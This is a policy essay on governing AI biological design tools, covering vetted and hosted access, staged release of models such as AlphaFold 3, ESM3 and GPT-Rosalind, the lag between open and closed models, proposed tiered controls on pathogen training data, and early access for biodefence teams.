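Staff at a new laboratory in a poor country may have excellent intentions but few publications, no well-known funder and perhaps only a free email account. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They would let such applicants show that they belong to a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of their affiliation. One of their interviewees wanted a person to make these decisions, because an automatic check could reject anyone with an unusual background.

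The laboratory would probably find it harder to qualify under the scheme in *Know Your Scientist*. A host might judge an institution by its biosafety committee, its record of following rules or its American federal funding, and a new laboratory may have none of these. An established institution could sponsor its researchers, but their access would then depend on the goodwill of another organisation, possibly a competitor.

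Some of the caution about new laboratories is reasonable, given the risk of accidents that GovAI describes. Helping these laboratories with training and safety staff is a better response to that risk than refusing them a hosted tool that might help with a local outbreak.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces this problem as it builds an AI platform for users around the world. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that CEPI will set clear, objective criteria for access in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, under a governing body that represents the people affected. These aims partly conflict. Fixed criteria are predictable but may exclude an unusual applicant, while flexible criteria leave more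 room for prejudice. CEPI could publish several acceptable ways to prove legitimacy and let rejected applicants appeal to people who know their region. The problem is more urgent in emergencies, because a laboratory that first applies during an outbreak can't wait months for an answer.

On a strict reading of these rules, a developer should turn down a government agency that refuses to describe its project, even though the agency is easy to identify and usually has plenty of staff and money. Access to the full model at level 4 requires a specific project that the developer can verify, and even hosted access requires a reason. Refusing could be difficult for a company if the agency is also its customer or regulator.

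One of the NTI case studies offers a partial solution. A group at an American national laboratory has a model that predicts how disease outbreaks would unfold in the United States. Only federal agencies may use it. An agency asks about a scenario, the group runs the model, and its experts explain the results in briefings. The agency doesn't need the model itself, but it must tell the group what it wants to know. A private developer could perhaps accept confirmation from a reviewer with a security clearance who had seen the project. If the reviewer worked for the same government, though, the developer would still be relying on that government's word. States can also hide behind front institutions, and Feldman and colleagues don't claim that customer checks would reliably stop them.

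### Cost, privacy and reproducibility

Many of the people who would have to run these systems think they aren't worth the cost. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) argues that most academic groups can't afford the servers for a hosted tool or the staff to maintain it, and aren't trained to decide which applicants to trust. Rivera concludes that managed access isn't the most appropriate control for current tools, and wants the government to first work out which abilities would be dangerous and how.

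The usual reply is that funders or the government should pay. Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the US government to run a central hosting and monitoring service. The national laboratories in the NTI case studies said they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed, while smaller organisations struggled with hosting and legal fees. Rivera also supports using national laboratories to host high-risk tools in future, so the disagreement is partly about whether any existing tools are risky enough to justify the expense.

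Some foreign scientists may not want to depend on public hosting by the American government, and free servers wouldn't change what universities reward. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, Turner (2026) draws on his experience on promotion committees, which took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. He doubts that they will give similar credit for a tool with restricted access. Funders could help by treating a well-run hosted tool as equal to an open release when they judge grant applications, but the first young researchers to choose hosting would still be taking a risk.

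The expense and inconvenience are easier to defend if the restrictions apply to few tools. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels, and level 1 tools need no checks at all. But even the simple registration required for the full model at level 2 could be hard to maintain in a laboratory whose staff change every few years.

Identity checks also create records that somebody could steal or misuse. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth's Driver's Licence Listed for $100 on Dark Web* (2026) reported that a criminal marketplace had listed more than 153 million scans of North American driving licences. One of the NTI interviewees said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

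Developers can reduce the first danger by collecting less information. In the NTI framework, a video call can replace government identification, and if universities vouch for their own staff, a host may not need passport copies. The second danger is harder to avoid because monitoring requires linking each person to a record of what they asked. Strict limits on how long hosts keep these records and who may see them would help, but a scientist who distrusts the government will still have good reason to avoid a government-run platform.

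Applying for access repeatedly would be another burden. Rivera praises the "passport" system at All of Us, an American research programme that holds genetic and medical data. Researchers request access once, complete training and can then start new projects without applying again, though they must describe each one. A similar system could work across many design tools. It wouldn't help a new laboratory much, however, because All of Us also requires the researcher's institution to sign a contract accepting responsibility for its users.

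Finally, scientists need to check one another's work. Hosted access makes this harder, and Rivera points out that they may waste time recreating a model as a result. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, even the peer reviewers couldn't see its code. Carter and Butchello reply that developers should accept peer review and reproduction as legitimate reasons for access to the full model whenever possible. Journals would also have to adapt. The group with the restricted outbreak model found very few journals that would publish results without open access to the model behind them.

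This leaves developers to decide which of their critics may inspect the model. A developer might refuse a sceptical rival because of a real security concern, or might use security as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. One participant in the NTI project suggested that journals create or support platforms for the tools they publish. A journal could then grant access to qualified reviewers even when the developer would prefer not to.

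## Staged release and how long a restriction lasts

Google DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code and weights for six months. By the time it released them to academics, other groups were already publishing their own versions. Many developers now use some form of staged release, moving a model from restricted to wider use in steps. The protection the early steps give depends largely on how soon someone else makes the same ability freely available.

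### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they interact with DNA, drugs and other molecules. When it was announced in May 2024, scientists could use most of its abilities for free on a web server, but they couldn't download the model. DeepMind made that decision with Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off company that uses the model to look for drugs. DeepMind thought a server struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting its business, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which quotes a report in *Nature*.

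DeepMind considered biosecurity, but that doesn't seem to be why it restricted AlphaFold 3. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, give the company's view that the model could be released safely. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts, and that *Nature* considers biosecurity when deciding whether to publish a paper without its code. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, points out that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as its reason for limiting access.

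Many scientists were annoyed. In a letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued that researchers had built a great deal on AlphaFold 2's open code, including new methods for designing proteins. DeepMind soon promised to release AlphaFold 3's code within six months. *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (Callaway, 2024) reports that by June several researchers were trying to build their own fully accessible versions.

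The first imitation, HelixFold3, came out in August 2024 under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 11 November, DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and offered the weights to academics. That month, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1, whose code and weights anyone could use for any purpose, and reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. It therefore took about six months for a comparable tool to become fully open. *Researchers introduce Boltz-1, open-source model predicting biomolecular structures*, from MIT News, lists a US defence agency's programme on medical countermeasures among Boltz-1's funders.

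DeepMind still attaches conditions to its own weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form limits them to non-commercial use, requires users to get them directly from Google, and leaves the decision to grant each request to Google's sole discretion. These conditions probably protect Isomorphic's business more than the public, because anyone Google turns away can download Boltz-1.

Other attempts took much longer. OpenFold3 is meant to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly, and in November 2024 BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* gave the end of that year as its expected release date. A year later, Drug Discovery Online (2025) still listed only a preview. A restriction ends when the fastest competent team publishes, however long the others take, and a popular tool attracts many teams.

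### ESM3 and Evo 2

ESM3 stayed restricted for longer, and its history is harder to interpret. The start-up EvolutionaryScale launched this protein design model in June 2024. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. EvolutionaryScale let anyone download a version with 1.4 billion for non-commercial use and offered larger ones through hosted access, at first to a limited group. In the company's own tests, described in its *ESM3*, larger versions solved harder design problems, so the open version gave outsiders the method but not the largest model's full ability. The company also left virus data out of the open version's training, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

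EvolutionaryScale promised to assess risks before each release and to keep publishing open models. It didn't cite any particular danger as a reason for hosting the larger versions, and it was also trying to build a business. Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale Launches with ESM3* describes plans to offer the full family of models through Amazon's cloud services, which nine of the ten largest drug companies already used. As Carter and Butchello note, companies that restrict tools like this often have both commercial and security reasons, which makes it hard to tell how much each mattered.

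Biohub, a non-profit started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, then recruited EvolutionaryScale's team, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026). In May 2026, 23 months after ESM3's launch, Biohub released the weights of two newer models, ESMC 6B and ESMFold2, under a licence that allows almost any use. The 23 months are only a rough measure of how long the restriction lasted, because the release didn't include the largest version of ESM3. Still, Biohub reports that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3, which is restricted, on a range of tests, so the best open tools no longer trail it in predicting protein structures.

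Biohub argues that openness lets scientists everywhere find treatments faster. Biohub (2026) describes using ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36–88% of the compact designs worked in the laboratory, and the computer search took days. Before Biohub released the models, its safety team assessed their risks, partly by comparing them with similar models that were already open.

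Comparing a new tool with those already openly available is a sensible way to judge one release, since withholding the tool achieves little if people can download an equivalent. The comparison is less reassuring when every developer relies on it. Each new model may be only slightly better than the last open one, so each release looks harmless, but after ten releases the open tools may be far more capable without anybody having decided that they should be. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* also describes guardrails that restrict work on controlled pathogens and toxins, but these are on its hosted platform, where researchers with a good reason can ask for more access.

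The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 without staging the release. It published the DNA model, which has up to 40 billion parameters, along with the code and training data. As a precaution, it had left the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants out of the training data. How long this omission limits the model's abilities with those viruses depends on access to the missing data.

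### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a general-purpose model adapted to the life sciences, so it is not strictly a biological design tool, but its launch was among the most restrictive. In April 2026 OpenAI offered it only to approved business customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the company wanted to help scientists while guarding against biological misuse. Customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and let only approved staff use the model, in a secure environment.

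Customers who failed the vetting for GPT-Rosalind could still get some of the same capability from OpenAI's ordinary models. On LABBench2, a set of tests based on research tasks, GPT-Rosalind beat the ordinary GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. On the other five, these customers lost little by using GPT-5.4. OpenAI also gave everyone a free add-on that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

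OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes an upgrade that added abilities from GPT-5.5. In September, nearly five months after the launch, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. It continued to vet organisations and did not release the weights, so it could still remove a customer or limit access to a smaller group again.

### Why restrictions wear off

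AlphaFold 3 was relatively easy to imitate because DeepMind had published a description of its method in *Nature*, most of the experimental structures it was trained on were public, and a university group or start-up could afford the computing.

ESM3 was harder to copy because training it took so much computing. EvolutionaryScale believed that no biological model had been trained with more, which would have made the largest version too expensive for most laboratories to reproduce. That barrier is temporary, since computing gets cheaper and developers find more efficient designs. Skilled help is also becoming easier to get. NTI's spring 2026 scan found that AI agents that write and run code had opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers.

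A restriction probably lasts longest when a tool depends on measurements that its developer made and kept private. Anyone who wants to imitate the tool then has to repeat the laboratory work, and faster computers don't help much with that.

Theft could suddenly end any of these restrictions. No theft is known in any of these cases, but that is weak evidence of good security, because a careful thief would not reveal it. Each approved user who receives the weights adds another place they could leak from.

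Staged release makes sense mainly because a developer can always release a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. The danger may also change after release. A model that only specialists can operate in 2026 might be easy for an amateur to use in 2028 if general-purpose agents improve, even though its weights are the same.

This is a good argument for testing a model properly before opening it. But it doesn't tell a developer when to stop waiting. Waiting always keeps the choice open, so the same argument would apply again next year. A developer therefore needs to say in advance what would justify the next stage, such as a particular test result or a defence that is ready to use.

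### The lag between closed and open models

The most recent estimate is that open-weight general-purpose models lag closed ones by about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

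The 93-day figure is the age of the best open model's ability, so it grows by one each day until a better open model appears. A better measure of how long a restriction lasted is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was only 64 days. Raschka gives the same figure for several other releases.

| Open-weight model | Days behind the first closed model with the same score, at release |
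|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Amazon Ergo is the best American open-weight model. Its longer lag matters to people who need an American model, but it didn't delay access for anyone else, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been out for four weeks.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the results on secret ones are probably more trustworthy.

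None of these estimates is for biology. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, warns that averages can hide a very large difference on a single test. Its author expects open models to keep up best in programming, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. In much of biology, data are scarce and checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. This suggests a longer lag, at least for abilities that depend on experiments.

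But biological tools can also be much cheaper to copy than chatbots, and most have no lag because their developers publish everything on the first day. NTI reports that this is beginning to change as companies build their advantage on private datasets and offer their strongest tools only through managed access. Biology may therefore end up with two kinds of tools whose lags are too different to average: those built on public data, which others can match within months, and those built on private measurements, which may stay ahead for years.

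GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, illustrates the difficulty. Less than seven months later, in November, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from September in general ability, so open-weight models had overtaken every closed model the public could use in April. This doesn't show that Kimi is as good as GPT-Rosalind at biology. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind partly on public benchmarks, and running the best open-weight models on the same benchmarks would be a much better way to compare them with it than using any general index.

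Raschka adds that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, a developer has longer than the published lag, and could use some of that time to prepare defences before anyone outside the company has the ability.

### What a delay is worth

In late 2023, Microsoft researchers began a confidential project on weaknesses in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. They had an unusually clear reason to delay publication, which was to allow time for repairs. People who find flaws in computer security often do the same. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and others. The team published in *Science* in October 2025, after manufacturers had widely adopted the repairs.

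The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to do with the data and code. Some wanted everything published so that people could check the work and build on it, while others wanted more held back. The team sorted the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and *Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed one like it.

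The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, runs the system. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system permanently, which few university laboratories could do. The rules allow the material to be opened once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The restriction has no fixed end date, so its length depends on the committee's judgement and on whether anyone else reproduces the results.

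People who favour staged release often argue that a delay is useful only if defenders use it. Suppose a new tool creates a danger that would take ten months to repair. If the repair starts only when the tool is released, people are exposed for ten months, whether the developer releases it at once or after a ten-month delay. The ten-month delay prevents this exposure only if defenders start the repair when the delay begins. If the delay were six months, people would still be exposed for four months even if defenders started then.

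Microsoft's software repair took ten months, longer than the usual lags. AlphaFold 3's six-month lag would have covered a little over half of that time, and the 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up would have covered about a fifth. A new vaccine normally takes much longer than a software repair. A restriction that lasts only a few months may therefore help with quick defences, but it can't give defenders enough time for the slowest ones, even if they work hard.

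A delay can help even if nobody uses the restricted tool in the meantime, because defences sometimes improve for unrelated reasons, such as when a new law requires more manufacturers to screen their orders. But a delay can also lock out scientists who would have worked on defences. A developer can reduce this problem by giving defenders early access. OpenAI gives vetted biodefence teams free use of GPT-Rosalind, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*, and DeepMind lets trusted researchers use its latest models to design countermeasures.

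To test whether a delay worked, researchers would need to know when defenders first got access and when an open tool first matched the restricted one on the relevant biological task. They would then count the defences finished between those dates, such as repairs in use or vaccine candidates that had passed a particular laboratory test.

The hardest part is estimating what the defenders would have achieved anyway with older, open tools. A developer that can't vet all its eligible applicants at once could admit them in random order and compare the early teams with those still waiting. With only a few dozen teams, this comparison would detect a large difference but probably miss a modest one. The developer could also use the same data to measure the harm from the delay, including how many legitimate scientists gave up or spent months rebuilding a tool that already existed.

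Developers have most of this information, but they publish mainly about their activities. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that DeepMind had formed more than 15 biosecurity partnerships in a year. That figure doesn't show how many defences, if any, will be ready before the abilities they guard against become openly available.

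## Controls on the training data

Computing power and code are now widely available, but new laboratory measurements on dangerous pathogens are harder to obtain because they require specialised facilities, trained staff and a lot of money. Some researchers therefore want to control the riskiest data before anyone trains a model on them. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed the most developed version of this idea, the Biosecurity Data Levels, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026).

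### Leaving data out of one model

Some developers already restrict training data voluntarily, as the makers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did with virus data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that this made both models noticeably worse on virus-related tests. In October 2026, AISI reported that this kind of filtering was effective and selective in open protein models, but that the effect might not last.

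Data that one developer omits usually remain on the public web, where other people can find them and add them to an open-weight model. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the senior author of the *Science* article, also complains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, so they have to guess what to omit.

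*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that other experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data limits dangerous abilities very much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The lower scores of ESM3 and Evo 2 on computer tests suggest that leaving out the data has some effect, but they don't show how much harder a real project would become.

Biological data may not stay scarce. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* notes that machines can do a growing share of the laboratory work that produces new measurements. If measurements became much cheaper, there would be more data to protect, and a group refused access could more easily produce its own data.

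### The five levels

A dataset's level, from 0 to 4, depends on how much the data is expected to help an AI model learn abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Level 1 data would teach a model only general patterns, while level 4 data bears most directly on pandemics in people. All other biological data, the vast majority, stays at level 0.

This differs from the usual way of regulating pathogens, which starts from a list of organisms. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) explains that American rules on the most dangerous pathogens govern who may physically possess them, not information about them. Under the new proposal, two datasets about the same virus could have different levels. For example, data on hospital admissions for influenza would be unrestricted, but some laboratory measurements of the virus would be restricted.

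*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by many of the same researchers as the *Science* article, suggests restrictions for each level. The restrictions accumulate, so level 3 includes those of levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Condition of access | Main protections added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Monitoring is optional |
| 1 | Managed access | Records of use and its purpose, limits on how much a user can download, software that looks for unusual activity |
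| 2 | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaked data |
| 3 | Approval of the particular use | Work inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of where the data came from |

For data at the top levels, researchers would run their code where the data are stored instead of downloading the data, as they already do with patients' medical records through OpenSAFELY in England. But training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most statistical analyses of medical data, and few existing secure environments could handle it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends that Congress pay for a suitable platform, which could then charge fees to cover its running costs. Without that funding, small laboratories might be unable to comply.

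A model can also reveal some of what it learned, so controlling the data means controlling the models trained on them. Researchers would not be allowed to remove the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data from the secure environment. All of Us, the American medical research programme, has a similar rule, and the National Academies committee therefore doubted that the programme was a good example for biological AI in general. A vaccine team could train a useful model in the secure environment but be unable to run it on its own computers or give it to a partner.

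The proposal could make it easier to release most other models openly. If the riskiest data are secure, a developer has less reason to worry that someone will download a model and train it further on those data. Data controls could therefore replace some restrictions on tools, but only if the data already public aren't enough to make a model dangerous.

### Why only new data

The proposal covers only data that scientists have yet to produce. Nobody can recall data or model weights once they are published. Restricting data that are already public would burden researchers who follow the rules and do little to stop anyone who had kept a copy.

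The controls would protect little at first. They would matter more over time if new datasets were much larger or more informative than the old ones. If better models could learn the same things from the plentiful data already available, the controls would achieve much less. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that the levels would then need revision, and presents them as hypotheses to test. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without a type of data and compare their worrying and useful abilities.

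Governments would need to agree on the rules before they pay for the next large data collections. The US government's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report on AI and biological weapons, wants to build "biodata factories" that produce the data needed to cure diseases. She says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that such projects could have tiered access from the start, so that only legitimate scientists use the riskiest datasets.

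### Who would decide

Suppose a university team plans a large set of measurements on a virus to help design a vaccine. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would work out the data's control level, ideally with a simple online tool. A university or regional committee would then have to check the decision by a guaranteed deadline. If the team thought the committee had set the level too high, it could appeal to an independent body. Scientists who wanted to use another team's data would also have a guaranteed deadline for a decision and a right of appeal.

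*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US funder of medical research, has usually overseen such matters but has left many decisions to committees at the institutions it funds. The paper argues that funders and institutions are too close to the research to judge its risks objectively.

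The rules would also apply to everyone, unlike the main American rules on the safety of genetic engineering, which bind only institutions that accept NIH money. A privately funded company can ignore those. If Congress didn't act, NIH could write a first version, but it would again leave out much of the private sector.

The Board's hardest job would be to make the levels precise. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises existing policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because people answer such questions differently. Yet it defines its own levels by what an AI system is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. According to the paper, the Board would replace this wording with a list of virus families, types of data and quantities. Such a list would be much easier to apply, but it would go out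 of date faster and would need careful handling, since it would show which data the experts feared most.

It is difficult to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. The National Academies committee therefore thought it infeasible to identify in advance and remove the data points that enable dangerous predictions, such as increased virulence, without losing related useful predictions, such as whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which would probably hinder research.

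Tiered access partly answers this objection, because approved scientists could still train models on the restricted data. But it doesn't make dangerous data easier to identify. A Board would miss some of it if the definition were too narrow, and would send many harmless projects through the approval process if it were too broad.

### Vaccines and the start of an outbreak

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Pannu, estimates that the restrictions would affect about 1% of biological data, but this could include much of the data a virologist works with. Level 1 would include new genome sequences from a wide range of viruses, and the World Health Organization (WHO) considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Public health laboratories would notice even the light checks at level 1 if they had to pass them every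 day.

The early weeks of COVID-19 are a good test case for the proposal, which Turner discussed in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* and again a month later in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). A genome sequence of the new virus became public on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates. Turner thinks much of this early research might have been placed at level 3 or 4.

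Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to be able to lift the restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. A rule that opened the data automatically when the WHO declared a pandemic wouldn't have solved this, because the declaration came in March, after the companies had chosen their candidates. Turner supports the proposal overall but wants an exception that doesn't require a committee to deliberate while a virus is spreading.

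Pannu points out in the interview that designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, and that clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. A week's delay at the start would be a small part of the total time, but it could still make the vaccine a week late, because trials can't begin until someone has chosen a candidate.

She also explains that the designers knew which protein to target because of years of research on the virus behind the earlier SARS outbreak. An exception for data on the virus causing the current outbreak might not cover research on its relatives. Even if it did, the data could not be made private again after the outbreak ended. It would be safer to approve vaccine teams in many countries before any outbreak, so that they could start work in the secure environment on the first day. The emergency exception would then matter mainly for people without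 prior approval.

### Slow or arbitrary committees

Scientists already have to ask NIH committees for access to people's genetic data, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that the committees can take months to screen requests. Some researchers have found the decisions arbitrary or obscure, or suspected a committee of blocking a line of research it disliked. Appeals are difficult or impossible. According to the National Academies, only federal employees sat on the committee for one large genetic database, and many researchers resented having no say in its decisions.

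The new proposal adds deadlines and independent appeals in direct response to these complaints. They would help, but the proposal doesn't specify how long a deadline should be or what happens if a committee misses it. Automatic approval would be risky for level 4 data, and automatic refusal would punish the applicant for the committee's delay. Sending late cases to the Board would avoid both problems, as long as the Board had enough staff. Publishing the number of refusals and the reasons for them, without revealing sensitive details, would also help outsiders spot a committee that treated some applicants unfairly.

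### Countries that don't join

A laboratory in a country without such rules could publish data that everyone else had agreed to protect. Scientists or companies might also move their work there to avoid the paperwork. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that the system can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules. It cites earlier agreements on sharing data, such as those of the Human Genome Project, as grounds for some hope.

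Pannu replies that governments share an interest in preventing pandemics. A state that released a pandemic virus would endanger its own people, and vaccinating them all in advance would be difficult to hide. She thinks China has as much reason as the United States to prevent a pandemic, so each might protect its data even without a treaty. She is more worried about small groups and individuals, and thinks even minor barriers would hinder them, because anyone can now access many datasets anonymously.

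This is plausible, but a shared interest doesn't guarantee that each country will do its part. A government might hope to benefit from other countries' caution while letting its own scientists publish freely and attract more attention. No one has measured how effective the minor barriers would be. They would be most useful if only a few laboratories could produce the riskiest data, because a handful of countries could then protect most of the new data by themselves.

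### A lead for whoever holds the data

Governments fund much of biological research and hold much of the resulting data. Judd notes that in the United States, NIH keeps a huge collection of genetic sequences, the Department of Agriculture keeps data on crops and livestock, and the Department of Energy runs a major database of genetic material from the environment. Judd proposes a pilot programme in which national laboratories would connect such collections. Each agency would keep control of its own data. Most of the data would be open, and approved researchers would analyse the sensitive part without removing it. A congressional commission had already recommended a single access point called the Web of Biological Data, but no law has created one.

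If a government paid for a large set of restricted measurements, its own scientists could train models on them before anyone else. Outsiders would need permission to use the data, and even then might not be allowed to take the finished model with them. A rival refused permission would have to repeat the laboratory work, so the government's lead could last much longer than DeepMind's did with AlphaFold 3.

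Governments also have reasons other than biosecurity to restrict data. The National Academies call high-quality biological data a "strategic national asset", and the commission's chapter on the subject is titled *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*. A government that sees data this way may deny foreign scientists access in order to protect its own industry, and cite safety as the reason. The Pathogen Data Board would be independent of the agencies that fund the research, but it would still be part of the same government. Foreign scientists who suspected that a refusal was really about competition could not examine the data to find out.

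## Trusted access for defenders and allied research

A company or government with a lead in AI can share it with people who work on defences by giving them a stronger model than the public can use, the same model a few months before the public gets it, or a version that refuses fewer of their questions. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its dangers.

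Defenders need a lead because their work is slower. An attacker can ignore safety rules and choose when and where to act, while a vaccine developer has to show that the vaccine is safe, make it in bulk and distribute it, sometimes to people far from a clinic. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out a plan to build the best defences with trusted partners before less responsible people can use similar abilities for harm. Good defences may also deter some attackers, as the title of Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' *Deterrence by Resilience* suggests.

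### From a head start to protection

Early access protects nobody until someone turns it into a product or service that people can use. For a vaccine, this takes five steps.

| Step | What AI might shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Very little | Vetting the team, signing contracts, setting up secure accounts |
| A candidate vaccine | Reading earlier research, proposing and ranking designs | Making the designs and checking them in a laboratory |
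| Testing | Planning trials, analysing results | Watching for side effects, waiting to see whether the vaccine protects people |
| Manufacture | Planning production, spotting faults | Converting factories, buying materials, checking batches |
| Distribution | Predicting where people will need doses | Transport, cold storage, clinics, public trust |

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, three days after the virus's genome became public. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 343 days after the genome's release. An AI model that produced the same design instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time.

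AI could help more by improving the choice of vaccine candidates than by speeding up their design. Suppose each attempt at a vaccine takes 20 days to design and 180 days to test, and half of all candidates fail. A team that tries one candidate at a time will need two attempts on average, or 400 days. Halving the design time would save 20 of those days. Raising the success rate from one-half to two-thirds would save 100, because the team would need only 1.5 attempts on average. Teams usually test several candidates at once in an emergency, so the real saving would be smaller, but choosing better candidates is still likely to save more time than designing them faster.

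Some defences, such as software that screens DNA orders, skip the slowest steps because they don't need a clinical trial or a factory, though manufacturers still have to test and install the software. Respirators and cleaner indoor air can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, even before anyone has identified the disease. OpenAI's plan includes both. These general defences are especially useful when a head start is short, because people can start on them before they know which danger a new model will bring.

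An earlier warning lets every later step start sooner. If cases double every five days, a warning ten days earlier comes when the outbreak is a quarter of the size. People still have to confirm the alarm and act on it, and they will soon ignore a system that often raises false alarms. OpenAI wants its early-warning tools to support existing public health institutions and asks those institutions to help work out where AI improves speed or accuracy.

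These institutions need public money. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that President Trump's 2027 budget request would cut $356 million from the main US agency for health emergencies and abolish a hospital preparedness programme. The request would spare work on medical countermeasures and the national stockpile. If Congress approved it, the United States might get candidate vaccines sooner but have hospitals less prepared for an outbreak.

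### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026, a month after it first released GPT-Rosalind to selected American customers. The programme gives teams free use of the model to build defensive tools, such as systems for detecting outbreaks, modelling their spread or screening DNA orders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that the programme is open to qualified applicants worldwide from universities, non-profits, companies or bodies linked to governments.

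Applicants describe the problem, why AI would help, what they will build and how they would recognise success. They must also explain how they will work responsibly and control access to the model. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. This is sensible, since giving one laboratory a free model protects more people if others can use what the laboratory makes.

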